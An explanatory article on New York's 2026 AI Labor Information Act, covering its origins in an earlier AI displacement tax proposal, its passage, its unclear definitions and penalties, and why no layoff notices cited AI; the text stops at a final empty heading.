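# New York's 2026 bill requiring employers to report how AI affects jobs

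## What did the New York legislature pass in June 2026?

In the first week of June 2026, the New York legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require employers to report each year how artificial intelligence has changed their staffing and what they use it for. It would cover any business operating in the state that has more than 50 employees or is publicly traded. Senator Michelle Hinchey of Kingston and Assemblymember Harry Bronson of Rochester, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. As of early December, Governor Kathy Hochul appears not to have acted on it. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it.

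A covered business would report every March 1 on the previous calendar year. It would estimate how many employees lost their jobs or some of their hours because of AI, how many people it hired or gave more hours because of AI, and how many previously filled jobs it decided not to fill again. It would also describe the purposes of its AI systems, any human oversight of them, and their use with sensitive personal data. The reports would go to the New York State Department of Labor (NYSDOL), which would write the forms and publish a yearly summary by sector, region and size of business. A business that failed to report could owe up to $500 a day, though it would have 90 days after a notice of violation to correct the problem.

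The two-page text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026), contains little else. It does not tax AI, limit its use or protect anyone's job. The sponsors call the bill the "AI Labor Information Act", but that name does not appear in the text.

New York's legislature consists of a 63-member Senate and a 150-member Assembly. Democrats control both chambers, and Governor Hochul is also a Democrat. A bill has to pass both chambers in identical words before it can go to her, which is why this one has two numbers, S8706-B in the Senate and A9581-B in the Assembly.

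### The tax that came first

Hinchey's first attempt was much more ambitious. In May 2024, she and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who chaired the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, introduced the New York Workforce Stabilization Act. According to *Senators Hinchey, Gonzalez Introduce The Workforce Stabilization Act* (Office of NYS Senator Michelle Hinchey, 2024), the act would have put a 2% surcharge on companies that used AI to replace 15 or more workers or relied on AI for data mining. The money would have gone to retraining, workforce development and unemployment benefits. The bill, *Senate Bill S9401* (New York State Senate, 2024), did not advance past the Senate Labor Committee.

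She reintroduced it in January 2025 as S1854, and Bronson introduced the same proposal in the Assembly a month later as A5429. The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A5429A* (2025) lists S1854 as its Senate version and S9401 as its predecessor. The "2025 tax bill" mentioned in press accounts was therefore a second attempt.

The New York State Senate's amended *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025) replaced the flat threshold of 15 workers with one that rose with the employer's size. An employer with 100 to 250 employees would have owed the surcharge if it terminated 25 workers, or substantially cut their hours, because of automation. The threshold was 50 workers for employers of 251 to 500, 100 for employers of 501 to 1,000, and 250 for larger employers. The surcharge was 2% of the company's "business income base", roughly the part of its profit that New York taxes, no matter how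 far the company exceeded the threshold. A company with 1,000 employees and a base of $10 million would have owed nothing for displacing 99 people and $200,000 for displacing 100. With 1,001 employees, it could have displaced 249 people without owing the surcharge.

A lot of money would have depended on a single count, which the company would have reported on its own tax return. Any business near the threshold would have had good reason to attribute its last few layoffs to something else. Some employers could have applied for a waiver from the displacement surcharge, such as those facing a labor shortage or needing the technology for farm production. The problem with the second surcharge, on data mining, was its breadth. The bill defined data mining as pattern-based queries, searches or other analyses of an electronic database, which covers most things a modern company does with a computer.

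The 2025 bill would also have barred employers with more than 100 people from using any AI system until they had assessed its likely effects, summarized its algorithms and training data, and estimated how many employees the technology had displaced and would displace. Employers would have had to submit the assessment to NYSDOL at least 30 days before putting the system into use. A company renting a chatbot from a vendor would often have had to describe training data it had never seen.

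Hinchey said she dropped the tax because one question kept coming back, "if you raise that tax, where does the money actually go?", and she and her colleagues lacked a clean enough answer, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System...* (2026). Both versions of the bill named destinations for the money, but the 2025 text let the labor commissioner decide how to divide it among retraining, workforce programs and the unemployment insurance fund, so perhaps she lacked a plan for dividing it. Oliver Roberts, who co-directs an AI program at Washington University's law school and worked with Hinchey on the revisions, objected for a different reason. He told the National Law Review that the state should not penalize companies for adopting technology that makes them more productive. A surcharge on profits would also have been much harder for legislators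 to support, although Hinchey did not mention that.

Hinchey's memo to colleagues, which *Businesses Must Report AI Hiring* reproduces, lists the 2026 bill's legislative history as "New Bill", but the bill clearly resembles the earlier proposal. Both would create section 201-j of the Labor Law under the heading "Artificial intelligence impact assessments", though the 2026 version no longer contains an impact assessment. The estimate of displaced employees, one of six items in the old assessment, became the main part of the new report. The 2026 bill drops the forecast of future displacement, so employers would only have to report on what has already happened.

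### From January to June

The Senate and Assembly versions moved through committees separately. The Senate dates below, except for the floor vote, come from FastDemocracy's *Requires covered businesses to annually report to the department of labor* (2026). The Assembly dates and the dates of both floor votes come from PRIA's page of the same title (2026).

| 2026 | Senate (S8706) | Assembly (A9581) |
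|---|---|---|
| January 7 | Hinchey introduces the bill; it goes to Labor | |
| January 15 | First amended print (A) | |
| January 21 | | Bronson introduces the bill; it goes to Labor |
| February 6 | | First amended print (A) |
| April 22 | Second amended print (B) | Second amended print (B) |
| April 28 | Labor sends it to Finance, 12-0 | Labor sends it to Codes |
| May 20 | | Codes sends it to Ways and Means |
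| May 28 | It moves from Finance to Rules, which sends it to the floor, 20-1 | |
| June 3 | | Ways and Means and Rules clear it; the Assembly passes it, 105-35 |
| June 4 | The Senate passes it, 38-22 | |

The April amendment mattered most because it lowered the size threshold from 100 employees to 50. This extended the bill to smaller employers six weeks before the vote, although sponsors usually narrow a bill to get it passed.

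The bill then moved quickly as the session ended. On June 3, it cleared its last two Assembly committees and passed the Assembly. June 4 was the Senate's last scheduled day, and the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026) opens with a clerk reading more than forty motions to replace a Senate bill with its Assembly counterpart, including one for Hinchey's bill. New York uses these substitutions so that both chambers pass the same text. The Senate set S8706-B aside and voted on A9581-B, so the bill would go to Hochul under its Assembly number.

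Hinchey and Bronson describe the support as bipartisan, which seems fair, though Republican support seems to have been limited. In the Senate's committees, three Republicans (Mario Mattera, Steve Rhoads and Robert Rolison) joined the unanimous vote in Labor, and six more voted yes in Rules. On the Senate floor, 22 senators voted no. Republicans won 22 Senate seats in the 2024 elections, so a straight party-line vote with three Democrats missing would produce exactly this tally. If that happened, nine Republicans who had voted to let the bill out of committee opposed it within weeks, which would not be strange, since a committee vote only sends a bill forward. In the Assembly, where Democrats won 103 seats in 2024, 105 members voted yes, so at least a couple of Republicans probably supported the bill. No Republicans co-sponsored it. Bronson's seven co-sponsors were all Democrats, and Hinchey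 had no co-sponsors in the Senate.

The Republicans who voted against the bill included Senator George Borrello and Assemblymembers Andrew Molitor and Joe Sempolinski, all from western New York, according to Whittaker's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*.

### The argument on the Senate floor

Hinchey said AI has good uses, but companies were laying off "thousands of people at a clip". She argued for the bill on the grounds that the state could not tell how large the change would be, how it would affect the workforce, or how much demand it would place on the unemployment system. The last of these is the most practical concern, because New York pays unemployment benefits and would like some warning before the claims arrive.

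This argument holds even if AI is not destroying many jobs, because it would also be useful to know if the reports showed few job losses year after year. In her memo, Hinchey cited an estimate that AI accounted for almost 55,000 layoffs nationally in 2025, but she acknowledged that other researchers expect AI to create jobs or free workers for more productive tasks.

Hinchey's floor speech emphasized mass layoffs, which the public can already see because they usually make the news. When a company loses forty clerks over two years and replaces none of them, it usually gets no coverage, and people outside the company may never know. Hinchey had asked in the memo whether AI would lead directly to layoffs or instead discourage future hiring through attrition. The bill addresses that question by requiring a count of unfilled positions, which is arguably a better reason for a new report than the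 layoffs she described to the Senate.

Borrello, a Republican from Sunset Bay, agreed that people worry about AI and jobs, but he thought the bill "very onerous". He objected first to the $500 daily fine, and then asked how anyone would know that AI was the cause. He gave the hypothetical example of using ChatGPT to make an ad and run his marketing, when he would once have hired someone. "I'm not sure if that counts, exactly," he said.

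His argument about the fine was weaker. NYSDOL would have to waive or reduce it for any business that fixed the violation within the 90 days, so the full amount would mainly affect those that ignore a notice. If left unpaid for a year, the fine could reach $182,500, which would hurt a firm of 60 people but hardly affect a large bank.

Borrello's ad shows how the count would miss some of the work that AI takes from people, even if every employer answered honestly. If he had let a marketer go and used ChatGPT instead, the marketer would presumably count as displaced. If the marketer had quit and he had not hired a replacement, the job would count as an unfilled position. But if he had never employed a marketer, and ChatGPT spared him from hiring his first one, the case would fit none of the bill's three estimates, which cover existing employees, people hired and positions "previously filled".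 A freelancer who stops getting work would also go uncounted, unless NYSDOL decides otherwise when it writes the forms.

Borrello's alternative was for NYSDOL to survey or contact employers itself. Mattera had already introduced a similar proposal on April 7, a bill directing the department to study AI's effect on job losses in the state, according to Legilist's *S 9819* (2026). It stayed in the Labor Committee, where Mattera also voted for Hinchey's bill three weeks later. A survey would spare most employers the paperwork, and NYSDOL could test its questions on a small sample before relying on them. But companies can ignore a voluntary survey, and those that have cut the most jobs have the least reason to reply. Mandatory reporting, which Borrello disliked, would get answers from companies that would rather not give them.

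Employers had lobbied against the bill with similar arguments. In its memo *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, the Business Council of New York State urged lawmakers on behalf of more than 3,200 members to reject the bill. The council called the attempt to separate AI's effects from ordinary restructuring and market shifts "statistically speculative" and objected that NYSDOL could add reporting requirements whenever it chose.

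### The campaign for a signature

On August 27, Hinchey and Bronson, who chairs the Assembly's Labor Committee, appeared in Rochester with union leaders to ask Hochul to sign the bill. The leaders came from the AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation; the Communications Workers of America, whose members include many call-center workers; and the Teamsters, best known for representing drivers and warehouse workers. They argued that New York should not wait until the technology has left workers behind, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). They also argued that yearly figures by industry and region would show where AI is removing or adding jobs, and therefore where the state should fund retraining.

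Some supporters in Rochester promised more than that. Dan Maloney, president of the area's labor federation, called the bill a "break wall against the AI tsunami" and said it would make employers report the human cost in lost jobs and reduced hours. Reporting would not itself prevent those losses, and employers would also report new hires and added hours. Bronson spoke of accountability for big business and big tech. Hinchey called the act "a starting point", as she had called the tax bill in 2024, and repeated her warning that AI could eliminate the first two-thirds of the career pipeline.

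An employer who hears all this may well conclude that the questionnaire is a first step toward something else, possibly the tax. Hinchey has not promised otherwise. Her public position is that the state needs data before it can decide on protections, and at least one business group finds that order reassuring. Upstate United, which lobbies for employers outside the New York City area, backed the bill. *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (FingerLakes1.com, 2026) reports that the group's executive director called gathering information before writing broader regulations a thoughtful approach. Upstate United saw the bill as a way to put off worse burdens, while the Business Council saw the same two pages as a burden in themselves.

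By early September, lawmakers on the sponsors' side were also arguing that AI was moving too fast to wait until the end of the year, when Albany usually settles many bills. Hochul cleared a batch of 61 bills in late November, but *Full list* (Clark, 2026), which reported on the batch, does not name Bronson among the lawmakers. The first reports would be due on March 1, 2027. If Hochul signs the bill in the last days of December and leaves that date unchanged, employers will have about two months to reconstruct a year of data that few of them were recording.

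## Who must report, and what must the report say?

Print B, the version that both chambers passed, defines a covered business as a business entity "doing business in the state" that either employs more than fifty people or is publicly traded. Summaries of the bill have paraphrased this definition in ways that would change who has to report. The New York State Senate's copies of S8706-B and A9581-B have the same provisions.

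### Who counts as a covered business

Private companies with more than 50 employees would have to report, as would listed companies of any size. A listed company with three salespeople in Manhattan would have to report and, on a literal reading, so would one that does business in New York but has no employees there.

It is harder to say whether private companies based mostly in other states must report. Suppose an Ohio manufacturer has 60 employees, one of whom sells its pumps from a home office in Buffalo. It does business in New York and employs more than fifty people, so it seems to meet the definition. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) described the bill as applying to businesses with "over 50 employees based in New York", which would exempt the manufacturer, but the bill's text has no such limit. The CHRO Association, a group of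 human resources chiefs, wrote in *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating Annual AI Workforce Impact Report* that most multistate employers would have to report "even without a meaningful New York footprint". That reading is closer to the bill's wording, although legislators writing about New York's labor market may well have had only New York's workers in mind.

The bill doesn't define "doing business" either. New York's tax and corporation laws have their own tests for it, but the bill does not refer to them. An Oregon retailer with 80 employees that ships sweaters to customers in Brooklyn could probably make a decent case that it is covered or that it is not.

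The bill also sets no date for counting employees. A ski resort in the Catskills might employ 200 people in February and 30 in July, so whether it has to report could depend on which figure it uses, such as its peak or its yearly average. Part-time workers presumably count in full, since the test is how many people a business employs. Because the test applies to each "business entity", someone who runs six restaurants through six separate companies, with 40 employees in each, might never have to report, even though the restaurants employ 240 people in total.

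The treatment of nonprofits matters more, because some of New York's biggest employers are hospitals and universities. Northwell Health, a nonprofit hospital system, often ranks as the state's largest private employer, but it is unclear whether it counts as a "business entity". The sponsors said in their August press release, published by the New York State Senate, that the bill would apply to "private employers". That would include Northwell and exclude city agencies and state universities. But the phrase comes from a press release, and a hospital's lawyers could argue that a charity is not a business and that the legislature could easily have added the word "nonprofit". Nearly all of New York's hospitals are nonprofit or public, so if neither kind had to report, the yearly summary would contain almost no hospital jobs.

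A covered business that uses no AI would still have to file, since the bill makes no exception for it. A roofing company with 55 employees and no AI would have to report zeros every March. This would mean extra paperwork for the company, but without the zeros NYSDOL could not tell companies unaffected by AI from companies that failed to file.

### The three staffing estimates

For all three estimates (jobs or hours lost, people hired or given more hours, and previously filled positions left unfilled), a change counts if it was "due in full or in part to use of artificial intelligence". The bill sets no minimum for "in part". Suppose a retailer closes 20 stores and lays off 300 people, mainly because of rent and falling sales, but also because new AI software lets its remaining staff handle more online orders. All 300 would be counted in the same way as 300 people whose work a chatbot had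 taken over entirely. This assumes the retailer can tell whether the software played a part, which is difficult.

The first estimate also combines lost jobs with lost hours. An accounting firm that gives 400 employees an AI tool and then cuts an hour from each one's week would report 400, the same as a firm that dismisses 400 people. The sponsors' press release lists displaced employees and reduced hours as separate items, and so does Workplace Privacy Report (2026), a legal blog by lawyers at the firm Jackson Lewis. But a single number covering both would satisfy the bill's text. NYSDOL could fix this by putting two boxes on the form, and it probably will.

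The estimate of unfilled positions has a similar problem. If a company lays off ten bookkeepers because of AI and never replaces them, it has displaced ten employees and also decided not to fill ten previously filled positions. On a plain reading, it would report ten in both places, and anyone who added the two figures would count twenty lost jobs instead of ten. The second figure is presumably meant to capture attrition, so the form would have to tell employers to leave out positions they had already counted as displacements.

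The wording is also vague about when to count an unfilled position. Suppose a receptionist quit in 2024, and in 2026 the company decides not to replace her because software now answers the phone. The position presumably belongs in the report on 2026, but it will still be empty in 2027, so some employers might count it again every year and others only once. A company that leaves a vacancy open for two years without formally deciding not to fill it might not count it at all.

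The hiring estimate will probably overstate how many jobs AI creates. The sponsors' press release refers to "new jobs created", but the bill's text covers employees hired. A company that loses an engineer and hires another to do the same AI work has hired someone because of AI without creating a job. At a company that sells only AI, every new hire, including accountants and cafeteria staff, is arguably due in part to the use of AI.

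### "Displaced", "artificial intelligence" and other undefined terms

A displaced employee most obviously means someone who loses a job, but it could also mean someone moved out of their old job and into another. Suppose an insurer buys software that processes claims and moves 12 claims clerks to its sales department at the same pay. The insurer could reasonably report either 12 displaced employees or zero. If it instead offered the clerks money to retire early and they accepted, it might say that they had left voluntarily and report zero. In both cases, the 12 old positions should still appear as unfilled, even if the summary shows no displaced workers.

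The bill does not define artificial intelligence, so employers could disagree about what to count throughout the report. A bank may have used statistical models to detect fraud for twenty years. A trucking company may plan its routes with software that its vendor began to call AI in 2024 after changing very little. A supermarket's self-checkout machines probably do not count as AI, but machines with a camera that recognizes vegetables might. Two supermarket chains that had each cut 50 cashiers could therefore honestly report different numbers, one 50 and the other zero.

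Legislators did define generative AI systems in another bill this year, which would have made operators warn users that the output may be inaccurate. It described them as "self-supervised" models that "emulate input data to generate synthetic content", according to Workplace Privacy Report. Clark lists a bill with the same purpose among Hochul's November vetoes. If the reporting bill had borrowed that definition, it would have covered chatbots and image generators but left out most software that scores loan applications, schedules shifts or steers warehouse robots, even though some of that software also replaces workers.

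The bill doesn't make clear whether employers must report jobs lost because of other people's AI use. The instructions for the three estimates refer to "use of artificial intelligence", without specifying that the employer has to be the one using it. A translation agency in Queens might never use AI and still lose half its customers to free translation tools. If it then lays off 30 translators, its former customers' use of AI has clearly displaced them. The general instruction that introduces the estimates refers to AI's effect on the company's hiring and, separately, to the nature of "its" AI use, so the agency could find support for reporting the 30 layoffs. It could also justify leaving them out, because most descriptions of the bill, including the sponsors', concern employers that adopt AI. The companies that AI hurts most may be those that compete with it, so this ambiguity could hide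 a lot of job losses.

### Where the jobs are

The bill's text does not limit the three estimates to jobs in New York. Suppose the listed company with three people in Manhattan has 20,000 employees elsewhere, and in 2026 it replaces 900 customer service workers in Texas with chatbots. It might report zero displaced employees, because none of the three in Manhattan lost a job, or it might report 900.

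The better answer is probably zero. NYSDOL's yearly summary is supposed to cover the effect of AI on hiring "in the state", which makes little sense if the numbers come from Texas. But that limit appears only in the instructions to the department, not in those to employers, so a careful company might report all 900 to be safe. If NYSDOL did not notice, that company's 900 could outnumber the combined losses at hundreds of small firms.

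The text also does not require employers to report their total number of employees, their industry or where the affected jobs were, even though NYSDOL would have to analyze the results by sector, location and size. Total headcount matters because ten displaced workers would be a sixth of the staff at a firm of 60 but a tiny share at a firm of 60,000. The department would need to ask for all of this on its forms.

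### Five items on how the business uses AI

The rest of the report would describe the company's AI use. A covered business would have to give:

- the objectives of its AI use
- any human oversight of the AI
- how often it uses AI, and for how long
- any use of AI with sensitive personal data, including the protections on storing and accessing the data
- its measures for oversight, reducing risk or otherwise protecting people

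The bill does not require employers to describe the tasks that AI systems perform, although the National Law Review wrote that it would. Under the bill, a law firm could state its objective as "to improve efficiency and client service", which would be true of almost anything it buys. A list of tasks would be more useful because it would show that the AI now reviews contracts, which junior lawyers used to do. To find out which jobs are at risk, NYSDOL would have to ask about tasks itself.

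The requirement to report the "frequency and length of use" works for an employee who opens a chatbot twice a day for ten minutes, but works badly for a spam filter that runs all the time or a company with 5,000 employees using a dozen tools. For many large employers, the accurate answer may be "all day, every day." It is also unclear whether "length" means minutes per session or years since the company started using AI.

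The bill also doesn't define sensitive personal data. A clinic that uses AI to write up patient notes clearly handles such data, but it is less clear whether a warehouse does when its cameras track how quickly people pack boxes. The second and last items both cover oversight, so many employers will probably use the same paragraph for both.

These five answers would mostly be descriptions, and NYSDOL would have to turn thousands of them into "aggregate data". It could do that by giving employers a list of purposes to tick, which would also make the answers easier to compare. The staffing estimates would be easier to aggregate because they are already numbers.

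### What NYSDOL would do

Besides writing the forms, the department could add reporting requirements related to AI's effects on hiring and business. The Business Council of New York State called this power "a blank check for administrative expansion". An employer that set up a system to answer one year's questions could indeed get different questions the next year.

But the same power would let the department fix many of the problems above without going back to the legislature. It could ask for total headcount, separate lost jobs from lost hours, and tell employers to count only workers in New York. It could also ask about freelancers, whom the three estimates leave out. Without this power, the state might collect answers to badly worded questions for years until the legislature amended the law.

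The bill would not give NYSDOL the power to exempt anyone or change the March 1 deadline. The department could explain how it interprets "business entity" or "doing business", but an employer who disagreed could argue from the statute's wording, and a court would make the final decision.

NYSDOL would have to review the reports and produce its yearly summary within 120 days of the deadline, or by June 29. It would send the summary to the governor, the temporary president of the Senate, the speaker of the Assembly and the minority leaders of both chambers, and post it online at the same time. The summary would have to include aggregate figures on how AI affects employment, what businesses use it for and how they have implemented it. Employers are worried because the bill doesn't keep individual reports confidential, though it doesn't require NYSDOL to publish them.

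If the 2027 legislative calendar is similar to this year's, when the Senate's last scheduled day was June 4, the first summary would arrive on June 29, after legislators had gone home. Most of them could not act on it until January 2028, two years after the earliest job losses it covers. Supporters have described the reports as a way to collect "real-time data", according to Bloomberg Law, and the law firm Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) uses the same phrase. But the figures in each summary would be between six and eighteen months old when published. That is normal for official statistics, but AI changes a lot in eighteen months.

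### The fine for not reporting

A report due on March 1 that arrived on September 1 would be 184 days late, and at up to $500 a day the fine could reach $92,000.

How much of the fine the company would pay depends largely on when NYSDOL sends a notice of violation, because the company's 90 days to fix the problem start only then. If the notice came on June 15, the company would have until September 13. It would have filed in time, and the labor commissioner would have to waive or reduce the fine. If the notice came on April 1, the 90 days would end on June 30, and the company could owe the full $92,000.

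The commissioner would have to waive or reduce the penalty once satisfied that the company had fixed the violation, because the bill uses the word "shall". Thompson Coburn and Workplace Privacy Report both wrote instead that penalties "may be waived or reduced". The bill sets no minimum reduction, so cutting a penalty from $92,000 to $90,000 would technically be enough.

Companies that realize their mistake and file late before receiving a notice could also fare worse than those that wait for one. The cure period begins "upon notice of a violation", so a company that files on April 15 without a notice is 45 days late, could owe $22,500, and has no cure period. A commissioner would be unlikely to punish it more harshly than a company that waited, and could set the fine at zero because the bill specifies only a maximum.

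The cure period also clashes with the deadline for the summary. For the 90 days to end by June 29, NYSDOL would have to send its notice by March 31, only 30 days after the reports were due. In that time it would have to work out which businesses had not filed, which would require a list of covered businesses. Its unemployment insurance records would help it find employers with staff in New York, but not the Ohio manufacturer's other 59 employees or a listed company with no staff in the state.

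An employer may face less risk from filing a false report than from filing a late one. Suppose a call-center company replaces 200 people with AI in 2026 and reports zero on time. The bill would not require the company to keep records of how it reached that figure, have an executive certify the report or submit to an audit. It also has no separate penalty for a false answer. NYSDOL could argue that an invented zero is not the estimate the law requires, and that the company has therefore failed to report. NYSDOL may also have general powers under other parts of the Labor Law to demand records. But it would need a reason to suspect the company, such as a mass layoff notice filed the same year. If the 200 left gradually and the company hired nobody in their place, there would be no notice to check.

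Most companies will not lie outright, but they will have several defensible numbers to choose from and little reason to choose the highest. The 90-day cure period would not change that, because a defensible low estimate is not a violation.

### How the bill changed between January and April

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026) shows how the definition and the staffing estimates changed over three prints. The Assembly's prints contain the same changes, and the row on the fine follows the Assembly's wording.

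| | Original | Print A | Print B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to New York | "Resident in the state" | "Doing business in the state" | "Doing business in the state" |
| Size of a private business | More than 100 employees | More than 100 employees | More than 50 employees |
| Displacements and hires | Due to "increased use" of AI | Due to "use" of AI | Due to "use" of AI |
| Relief from the fine | The commissioner may reduce it if the failure was in good faith | The commissioner must waive or reduce it if the business fixes the violation within 90 days of notice | Same as print A |

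Under the original wording, a bank with its headquarters and legal home in North Carolina might not have had to report even if it had 3,000 employees in New York, because it was arguably not "resident" there. That could have left many New York jobs out of the survey. Changing the phrase to "doing business" fixed this, but it also brought in the listed company with three salespeople and the manufacturer with one. A phrase such as "employs more than fifty people in the state" would have covered the bank but not the manufacturer. It is unclear why the sponsors did not use it.

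Lowering the threshold brought in private businesses with 51 to 100 employees. Businesses of this size rarely have anyone whose job is to keep track of AI, though their reports should be shorter than those of larger firms. The change did not affect listed companies, which had to report at any size under all three versions of the bill.

The change from "increased use" to "use" affects what employers would count. Suppose an insurer bought claims software in 2024, has used it at the same level since, and in 2026 lays off the 20 people whose work the software had taken over. The insurer would report 20 under the final wording, but could have reported zero under the original because its use of AI had not increased that year. Companies often take a year or two to cut jobs after buying the technology, so the old wording could have missed many of the losses that the sponsors want to measure. The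 new wording makes hiring harder to report, because a company that has used AI in everything for years has no clear starting point for deciding which new hires are due to it.

The original's third estimate, on unfilled positions, already referred only to "use", so employers would have had to apply one test to people they laid off and another to people they did not replace. Print A removed that inconsistency. The Business Council's memo against print B still quotes "increased use", which was no longer in the bill. The Council's main complaint, that employers cannot separate AI's effects from those of everything else, also applies to the new wording.

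The rules on fines also changed in print A. In the New York State Senate's copy of the original Assembly bill, the commissioner could reduce the fine for a business that proved its failure to report was in good faith. Good faith no longer matters under print A, in the New York State Senate's copy, or under print B, though Thompson Coburn still described the final version as a "good faith" cure provision. A company that deliberately ignored the deadline would get relief if it satisfied the commissioner on day 89, while a company that sincerely believed it was exempt and spent 100 days arguing about it would have no right to relief. This is easier to administer because nobody has to judge an employer's motives, and it lets the Ohio manufacturer wait for a letter to find out whether it has to report.

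### A first report on 2026

Like many New York bills, this one would "take effect immediately". If Hochul signs it in December 2026, the first report would be due on March 1, 2027, and would cover all of 2026, including the more than five months before the legislature passed the bill and the months between its passage and her signature. The bill has no exception or simplified report for the first year.

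Employers had no duty to record AI's effects on jobs in 2026, but they may have to report on that year anyway. Workplace Privacy Report noted in June that, with the bill unsigned, there were "no imminent mandatory action items". In July, the National Law Review warned that employers would need to track AI's effects for the rest of 2026.

A company that laid off 40 people in February 2026 might have to ask a manager a year later whether a new AI system had influenced the decision, if the manager still works there. Payroll records would show who left and whose hours changed, but probably not why. However, the bill requires only estimates, and a company that made a reasonable attempt and filed on time would face little risk.

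The timeline might be harder for NYSDOL than for employers. If Hochul signed on December 31, the department would have 60 days to write the forms, define "displaced", set up a way to receive the reports and tell businesses about the law. The bill sets no deadline for the forms and does not excuse employers from reporting if the forms are late. A company could in theory owe $500 a day for failing to submit a form that NYSDOL had not yet designed, but the department could delay sending notices, and the fine has no minimum.

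Thompson Coburn suggested that Hochul might sign the bill with an agreement to delay the first deadline. A delay would give everyone time to prepare, but if the first reports were due in March 2028 and still covered only the previous year, as the bill now provides, the state would never collect reports on 2026.

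## What happened when New York asked about AI on layoff notices?

New York already asks some employers whether they are cutting jobs because of technology. Governor Hochul had the question added in March 2025 to the notice that companies send NYSDOL before a large layoff. By early 2026, 162 companies had filed notices, and none had cited AI. The AI Labor Information Act would require many more employers to answer more questions, so it matters why no company answered yes to this one.

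### Who files a layoff notice

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988 makes large employers give 60 days' warning of a mass layoff. New York's own, stricter WARN law requires employers to give 90 days' notice to the workers, their union, NYSDOL and several local bodies, including the school district, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Labor Law Section 860-B*.

The law applies to businesses with at least 50 employees, usually leaving out part-timers. Under the definitions in New York State Senate's *Section 860-A*, a business has to file if, within 30 days, it:

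- lays off at least 25 people who make up at least 33% of the staff at one site
- lays off at least 250 people at one site, whatever their share of the staff
- closes a site, or an operating unit within it, and at least 25 people lose their jobs

Some relocations and deep cuts in hours also require notice. Employers can't easily avoid the law by splitting up a layoff. Under New York State Senate's *Section 860-E*, smaller rounds at the same site within 90 days count together unless the employer shows they had separate causes.

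These thresholds would miss many of the job losses people expect from AI. If a bank with 5,000 people in a Manhattan tower used AI to cut 200 jobs across a dozen departments, it would not have to file, because 200 is below 250 and only 4% of the staff. If it closed its 30-person help desk instead, it probably would have to file, since the help desk could count as an operating unit.

### A box on the form

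Hochul announced the question in January 2025. Her labor commissioner, Roberta Reardon, wanted data "coming from the employer, not just somebody making it up", as Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) reported. She also acknowledged that an AI-related layoff would be hard to define.

NYSDOL added the question two months later. An employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, then specifies the technology, such as AI or robotics. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*, noted that the department had not defined AI for this purpose.

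The legislature did not change the WARN law to add the box. The department may have relied on its own regulations, which require employers to supply "any additional information required by the commissioner", according to Justia's *Section 921-2.3*.

In the first eleven months or so after New York began asking about AI, the state received more than 750 notices covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none listed AI as a reason, according to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* Employers file separately for each site, so the notices came from just 162 companies, including Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. All three had talked about adopting AI tools, but none selected the technology box, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026).

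No notice had yet cited AI by May, when lawyers at Hunton Andrews Kurth reviewed the first year in National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). On December 3, Giella (2026) reported the same in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, but gave no newer count.

The box covers all automation, including warehouse robots and ordinary software. Companies have long replaced workers with machines, so it would be strange if new technology had contributed to none of the 28,300 layoffs at these 162 companies.

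### Why nobody ticked it

Most of these layoffs may have had nothing to do with AI. Employers gave reasons such as economic circumstances, bankruptcy, the end of a contract, a sale or a relocation, according to the National Law Review. When a caterer loses its contract at a stadium and lays off 80 people, AI probably isn't involved. The WARN thresholds also make notices more likely for this kind of layoff, because a closing or a lost contract can easily eliminate a third of the jobs at a site, while AI is more likely to remove a few at a time.

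But even if few of the layoffs involved technology, it's hard to explain why no company reported any. If technology had contributed to layoffs at just one in fifty of these 162 companies, and they had all answered honestly, there would be only about a 4% chance that none would answer yes. Employers nationwide attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, according to figures Giella cites from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so a proportional share would be more than 3,000. Many of those cuts would have been too small or too scattered to require a notice, but probably not all of them.

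Some employers may not want to admit that AI contributed to their layoffs. The first company to tick the box would probably make national news, and its remaining employees would wonder who was next. Each month without a positive answer makes the first one more newsworthy, so a company that would tick the box if several others already had might not be willing to go first.

Employers have some reasons not to lie. The WARN rules that New York State (2023) amended require the person who signs a notice to attest that everything in it is true. Michael Jakowsky, an employment lawyer at Jackson Lewis, told Bloomberg Law that NYSDOL staff often contact employers about their notices and sometimes audit them. His colleague Felice Ekelman suggested that the department could interview the laid-off workers. But both spoke before the box existed, and NYSDOL does not appear to have publicly challenged any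 company for leaving it blank.

Employers may not need to lie to avoid reporting AI, because the form gives them other true answers. A company that lays off 300 people because software is cheaper can truthfully cite an economic reason. GovTech describes the technology box as one of several options employers choose from, which would let a company pick the least embarrassing reason that applies.

It's also unclear what a blank box means. Gutstein and Uddin called the box mandatory, but the Hunton lawyers thought employers might wonder whether they had to answer, and whether AI had to be the only cause or just one of several. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the company Guardian HR, told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." An employer could leave the box blank because the answer is no, because nobody asked the managers who planned the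 layoff, or because its lawyers decided the question was optional.

Finally, AI may be reducing jobs mainly through slower hiring. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Goldman Sachs found AI-related "hiring headwinds" in official and unofficial employment data, though only in a narrow set of industries. The WARN law excludes people who quit or retire, so a company that shrinks by not replacing them never has to file. This could explain how New York might lose many jobs to AI with few mass layoffs. It can't explain why a company that replaced people with AI and filed a notice would leave the box blank.

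Technology probably played no part in most of these layoffs. It probably contributed to a few, but the vague form made it easy for employers not to mention it. The count of zero is therefore weak evidence about AI's role in mass layoffs and almost no evidence about its total effect on jobs.

### How New York could find out

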